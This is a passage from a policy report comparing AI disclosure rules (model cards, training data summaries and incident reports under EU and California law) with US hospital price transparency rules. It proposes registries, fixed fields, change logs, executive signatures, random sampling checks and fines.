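Any incident data made public will be hard to combine across countries if each government uses different fields. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents that governments may choose to adopt. Its 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, include the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the industry, and the AI system involved.

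The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could lead to harm. Regulators could use this distinction to count near misses separately from injuries, but the four items on California's form don't allow that. Standard fields would also let analysts group all the cases in health care, for example, or recognize when two countries had reported the same event.

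The OECD's 29 fields may be too many for a company that is still trying to stop an attack. The FDA's experience suggests that people will leave difficult fields blank, which is more likely here because most of the fields that would help explain an incident are optional. A regulator could require the OECD's seven compulsory fields immediately and the rest after the emergency, much as Europe's Code already requires a final report after the first notice.

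Adding fields to a form that describes one event won't provide the denominator for an incident rate. Developers would have to report the number of users and hours of use separately. Large developers could add both numbers to the risk summaries they already send Cal OES.

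## Which lessons from health prices apply to AI disclosure rules?

CMS has spent more than five years fixing the hospital price transparency rule, and officials who write AI rules can copy the fixes that worked. How much they should copy depends on how closely AI developers resemble hospitals. Both behave similarly when a law makes them publish something they would rather keep secret. But a model's risks are harder to state than a price, and the market for advanced models has fewer companies and changes much faster than the hospital market.

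### Where the comparison holds

Hospitals sued to keep their negotiated rates secret, and xAI sued over California's training data law. In both industries, the first company to publish takes a risk that its rivals avoid. A hospital that posted its rates early showed them to competitors whose own were still hidden. Open Future suspects that AI developers ignored the EU's summary requirement for a similar reason, and describes a "game of chicken" in which each waited for another to publish a full summary first. Enforcing one deadline for everyone removes most of that disadvantage.

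California has also repeated CMS's early mistake of leaving the format open. SB 53 and AB 2013 list topics but let each company choose the layout, much as the hospital rule did until 2024. The state's earlier privacy law didn't standardise companies' disclosures either, and Shen and colleagues recall that critics called them "functionally useless".

Officials in both fields mainly check that a document exists and is filled in, so a vague but accurate document can pass. *EU AI Act training transparency* gives the example of "publicly available" data, a phrase the EU template never defines. A developer can use it for a curated research collection or for most of the web.

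Intermediaries do much of the reading in both fields, but their funding differs. Hospitals and insurers pay vendors to analyze price data because they can win or lose millions in one negotiation. Hardly anybody would pay to learn which version of Common Crawl an AI developer used. A university group grades the training data summaries that the EU requires. Companies may well pay for advice on which model to buy, but intermediaries who read disclosures for authors or the public will probably need grants.

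### Where it breaks down

Prices turned out to be complicated even though an auditor can check a negotiated rate against the contract. Auditors have no equivalent record for checking an estimate of the probability that an AI model will help someone make a weapon. Fung, Graham and Weil thought disclosure suits problems where people agree on a simple measure, and there is no agreed measure for catastrophic risk.

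The person who reads a price usually benefits from it. Muhlestein told McCrear that an employer could save more than 30% by choosing the cheapest network in its area and steering staff to cheaper doctors and hospitals. That figure is optimistic, but the saving would go to the employer that did the work. A company that chose the AI model least useful to terrorists would mostly be protecting strangers, and might get a weaker product. Customers are therefore unlikely to push developers to reduce catastrophic risks, so officials will have to do it. Customers have a much better reason to compare models on risks they bear themselves, such as prompt injection.

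There are thousands of hospitals and only a few leading AI developers. At its minimum of 200 full reviews a month, CMS would need about two and a half years to review every hospital once. An AI regulator could read every leading developer's documents each year. But researchers learned something about prices by comparing hundreds of hospitals that disclosed more with others that disclosed less, and half a dozen developers are too few for that kind of comparison. If AI disclosure works, the evidence will come mostly from individual cases.

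AI buyers also have more choice than patients. According to NCPA, speakers at the launch of the new insurer rule said that patients shop around for drugs in a way they don't for procedures. Renting an AI model is more like buying a drug, because the same product is on sale everywhere and a buyer can often switch without leaving the office.

Delay matters more for AI disclosure because models change faster than health prices. According to CMS, insurers could move to quarterly files partly because their rates change little from month to month. Anthropic now publishes a system card for a new model every two or three months. CMS made its hospital template compulsory three and a half years after the rule took effect, and three and a half years ago OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. If a regulator took as long to require a template for model cards, several generations of models would be released first.

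Finally, CMS plans to make insurers' price files smaller because they were too big. Similar changes would do little to improve the training data summaries, which are too vague. Rules that force companies to be specific would help more. Model cards are long, but they aren't full of ghost rates, so cutting them the same way would remove detail that experts want.

### What the AI laws already include

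The table compares three AI disclosures with seven repairs. CMS has made or proposed some of these repairs to the health rules, but the rules still lack others, such as a single registry and random accuracy checks.

| Repair | EU training data summary | SB 53 transparency report | AB 2013 training data summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public registry | No | No | No |
| Fixed fields | Yes | Topics, but no layout | Topics, but no layout |
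| Exact model version | Yes, but one document can cover several models | Release date only | Not required |
| Change log | No | Only for material changes to a large developer's safety framework | No |
| Named signatory | No | No, though the law bans false statements about catastrophic risk | No |
| Random accuracy checks | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Probably $2,500 per violation |

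### One registry, with exact model names

CMS never built a central collection of price files. It relied on links from each company's own website, and proposed that insurers also post a contact name and email address for their files. Leaving the files on company websites was reasonable when some were a terabyte. The AI documents are far smaller, and the AI Accountability Lab's two lists of models with and without summaries have only 126 entries together. One ordinary website could hold all the documents and keep old versions, whereas insurers have been free to delete their old price files.

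California already runs a registry for data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information. Brokers pay an annual fee that funds it, and the state's privacy agency has taken action against some that failed to register, according to Shen and colleagues. An AI registry could work the same way, with a fee that rises with revenue so that a two-person company pays almost nothing.

Developers would have little reason to object to the cost of submitting a document they must publish anyway. The regulator might be more reluctant, since everyone could see which companies hadn't filed and ask why the regulator hadn't acted. It would also have to decide who must register. AB 2013 covers even startups that adapt somebody else's model, and thousands of them could file nearly identical pages. A short entry would be enough for these companies. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the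 EU template should show whether a summary covers a new or modified model, and either link to the original model's summary or explain why none exists.

The registry would need exact model versions so that readers know which model a document covers, just as price files need provider numbers. Blankvoort and colleagues also want fields for the document's version, its date and its predecessors. Developers could fill in all of these with a few lines of typing. Companies might reasonably object that they adjust their products constantly and would need a new entry each time. The registry could avoid that by giving an identifier to each trained model and listing its safeguards separately, as it would have to for Fable and Mythos.

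### Fixed fields, but not too many

Hospitals asked CMS for a template because guessing what the government wanted was expensive. Small AI developers might want one for the same reason. They have earned most of the best grades for the EU's summaries, which suggests that a developer can complete a form without a legal department.

*Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025) proposes starting with a minimal standard and letting it grow, which is a good answer to the usual objection that a form fixed today will omit tomorrow's risks. Its example is computer networking. European telephone monopolies and most governments backed Open Systems Interconnect, a complete and carefully planned design with seven layers. Meanwhile, researchers built the internet on much simpler protocols that already worked, and those became the standard.

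For model cards, the minimal standard could be a short label with the results of a few shared safety tests. The developer would list the model version, number of attempts and tools beside each score, and everything else could stay in prose. Perault's free speech objection to compulsory predictions would be weak here because test settings are facts. Recording these settings would take a developer an hour or two, since its staff chose them.

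For training data summaries, the EU could define "publicly available", require developers to state which version of a public archive they used, and replace some tick boxes with percentage bands. Developers will object that proportions reveal trade secrets, but wide bands would address much of that concern and still show roughly how much of the data they had licensed. Blankvoort and colleagues also ask developers to state when a field doesn't apply. This would avoid a problem with hospital price files, whose users had to guess what an empty cell meant.

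Regulators should expect scores to fall at first, as hospital compliance did when CMS made its template compulsory.

### Change logs

Some users told CMS that they couldn't keep up with insurers' monthly files, and the proposed change log would help such users. Readers of model cards have a similar problem, since even Mowshowitz now concentrates on what is new.

Anthropic and OpenAI already list corrections to their cards. A more useful log would compare each card with the previous model's and list every test the company dropped, threshold it moved and setting it changed. Staff know these things when they write the card, so the log would take little extra work. A company that had quietly loosened a threshold would dislike having to disclose it, which is a reason to require the log. Listing all changes would also leave less room for argument than SB 53, which requires a justification only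 for "material" changes. Small developers that release one model and rarely update it would have almost nothing to record.

### Who should sign?

Senior hospital officials must vouch for their price files, and insurers' executives will soon have to do the same. AI developers that sign Europe's voluntary Code of Practice have a related duty. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must allocate four responsibilities for managing risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official can then find out who is responsible for a risk, but no executive has to sign a particular model card.

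Adding a signature takes little effort. The main burden is the internal checking that a sensible executive will demand before signing, which is also the main benefit. Executives will object that they can't certify a forecast, and they have a point. A hospital's chief executive signs for prices written in contracts, while a developer's would be signing for a judgement that a model probably can't help make a new weapon. If the executive were personally liable, a careful lawyer would make that judgement vaguer.

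The signature should therefore cover only facts, such as the test settings, the data sources and a statement that the company has reported every result on the required tests. A signature would do very little under AB 2013 as it stands, because an executive could safely sign Google's sentence that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. In a small company the founder would sign, probably without a lawyer, so the penalty for an honest mistake should be light.

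### Checking a sample

Oz said at the October launch that the government relies on "the good guys" to identify companies that break the price rules. That can work for prices because every contract has two parties, so an insurer can see that a hospital has posted the wrong rate, and a researcher can compare the hospital's and insurer's files. Except for licensed datasets, only the developer has a record of what data it used, so officials would have to check the developer's records themselves.

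Random checks can find large omissions with little work. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, including a pirate library of 200,000 novels that it left out of its summary. If an official drew 1,000 documents at random, the chance of finding one of the novels would be only 2%. But novels are long, and these would make up about 0.27% of the text. If the official instead drew 1,000 short passages of equal length at random, the chance of finding part of at least one novel would be about 93%. The official could then ask the developer where the novel came from.

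A dishonest developer could remove the novels before the inspection. Researchers can partly check for this, because a model usually predicts text it trained on better than text it didn't. Shen and colleagues point out that such methods are better at confirming that disclosed data was used than at proving that nothing is missing. They advise legislators not to require statements that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them.

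Checking a model card would mean rerunning a few of its tests. A hacking test with 100 puzzles and 12 attempts at each would cost $12,000 for 1,200 runs, assuming $10 a run. Exercises with teams of human experts would cost far more. Staff would be harder to find than money. The FDA had scientists and still gave up random checks on food labels, and Shen and colleagues say government agencies have few AI experts, if any. They also cite evidence that policing documents can draw officials away from pursuing worse conduct.

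Developers will object that inspectors could leak their data or methods. The main burden on a small developer would be time, because answering an inspector's questions could occupy half its engineers for a week. A regulator could inspect every large developer each year and choose a few small ones by lottery.

### Making silence expensive

Inspections and fines deter omissions better together than either does alone, because a company will leave something out if it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer thinks that naming its sources would add €15 million to its expected legal costs. If it has a one in 20 chance of being caught, only a fine above €300 million will deter it, and the EU's limit of 3% of turnover allows that only for companies with more than €10 billion in turnover. If inspections raise the chance to one in two, a fine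 just above €30 million is enough, and the EU can impose that on a company with slightly more than €1 billion in turnover.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since the law counts developers as large only if their revenue exceeds $500 million. AB 2013's penalties would probably be smaller still. In Europe, the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Losing the European market could cost a developer more than any fine, but officials will hesitate to restrict sales because a developer left a field blank on a form.

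Large fines can do harm too. The EU's €15 million limit applies even to a developer that earns €1 million a year. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends that the AI Office go after the biggest companies and avoid hurting smaller ones that act in good faith, which seems right.

A legislature could instead reduce developers' incentive to withhold information, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a training data summary as evidence in a copyright suit. The FAA does something similar when it waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. Copyright holders would object strongly, because they want the summaries partly so they can sue. Such protection makes more sense for incident reports, where the public benefits most from candour.

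### Alternatives to publication

Some information is too sensitive to publish or would be useless to the public, and companies could show it only to a regulator. The AI Office titled its first formal letters to developers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Officials can ask follow-up questions, and a company can answer without telling its competitors.

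Confidential access works only if the regulator is competent and has enough staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in Europe that the Commission was enforcing the AI Act too slowly and with too few resources. The surgical stapler reports showed that a secret file can hide a danger for a long time. A regulator can limit that risk by sharing what it has learned with a wider group without naming companies. In November the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose members represent commercial and non-commercial views, on recent AI incidents and capabilities.

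Vetted researchers could see more than the public and would have more time than officials. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. AI developers have so far granted access on their own terms, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of records. A legal right of access would let researchers request records from other days and criticise a company without fear of losing its cooperation. Developers would worry about leaks and have to pay for a secure place for the researchers to work. Limiting the duty to provide access to the largest companies, as the Digital Services Act does, would exempt small developers.

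An outside auditor can examine everything and publish only a conclusion. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The AI Disclosures Project points out that auditors can now work remotely, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined and others that lets an outsider analyse data without seeing the private parts. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. Without a common standard, the auditor can confirm only that the company followed its own safety framework, which may be a poor one. Audits also cost a small firm a much larger share of its income than a large one.

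The last alternative is membership access, which would tell the novelist whether her book was in the training data without releasing anything else.

The service would need limits. A competitor could submit millions of web addresses and reconstruct the developer's list of sources from the answers. Someone could also enter a guess about a neighbour's illness and learn whether it appeared in the data. The AI Disclosures Project proposes giving information to a trusted intermediary that reveals it only to people with a right to know, such as copyright holders. The novelist would prove the book was hers, and the intermediary would cap the number of questions.

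A developer would have to build a searchable index of everything it trained on. Shen and colleagues expect finer searches, down to paragraphs or sentences, to be more useful but to need more computing, and they want research into compact indexes that would reduce the computing needed. Small developers that use only public datasets could share one index of those datasets. The largest developers would object most, because every "yes" to a search could start a lawsuit. They would be tempted to answer "no" falsely, so the search service would need inspections and large fines.

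Queries suit copyright questions, audits suit model cards, and serious incidents need an official who can demand answers. Each of these alternatives would still need a short public record of which requests and audits had taken place, so that outsiders could tell whether anyone was using the powers.

### The five tests applied

The table applies the earlier five tests to the documents as they stood in December 2026, for the readers most likely to use them.

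| | Model cards | Training data summaries | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | A company choosing a model to build on | An author or publisher, or a journalist or lawyer helping one | A regulator, such as Cal OES or the AI Office |
| Decision it could change | Which model to buy, and where to keep a human check | Whether to sue, seek a licence or block a crawler | Whether to investigate a developer or warn others |
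| Can the reader find it? | Yes, for the leading developers | Often not, and 46 models appear to have none | Yes, if the company files one; the public can't |
| Can the reader compare it? | Usually with the same company's last model, seldom with a rival's | Yes for tick boxes, no for websites | Barely, because the forms differ and lack figures on use |
| Can the reader trust it? | Partly, since companies run most of the tests themselves | Not much, since nobody audits the data | Unknown, since nobody outside can tell whether companies report everything |
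| Does it cost less to use than it is worth? | Yes for a large purchase, no for most individuals | Rarely, because it is quick to read but contains little | Probably, though a short Californian report will leave many questions |
| Can the reader act on it? | Yes, by renting another model | Yes with a crawler's name, rarely otherwise | Yes in the EU, which can demand answers and impose fines; less so in California |
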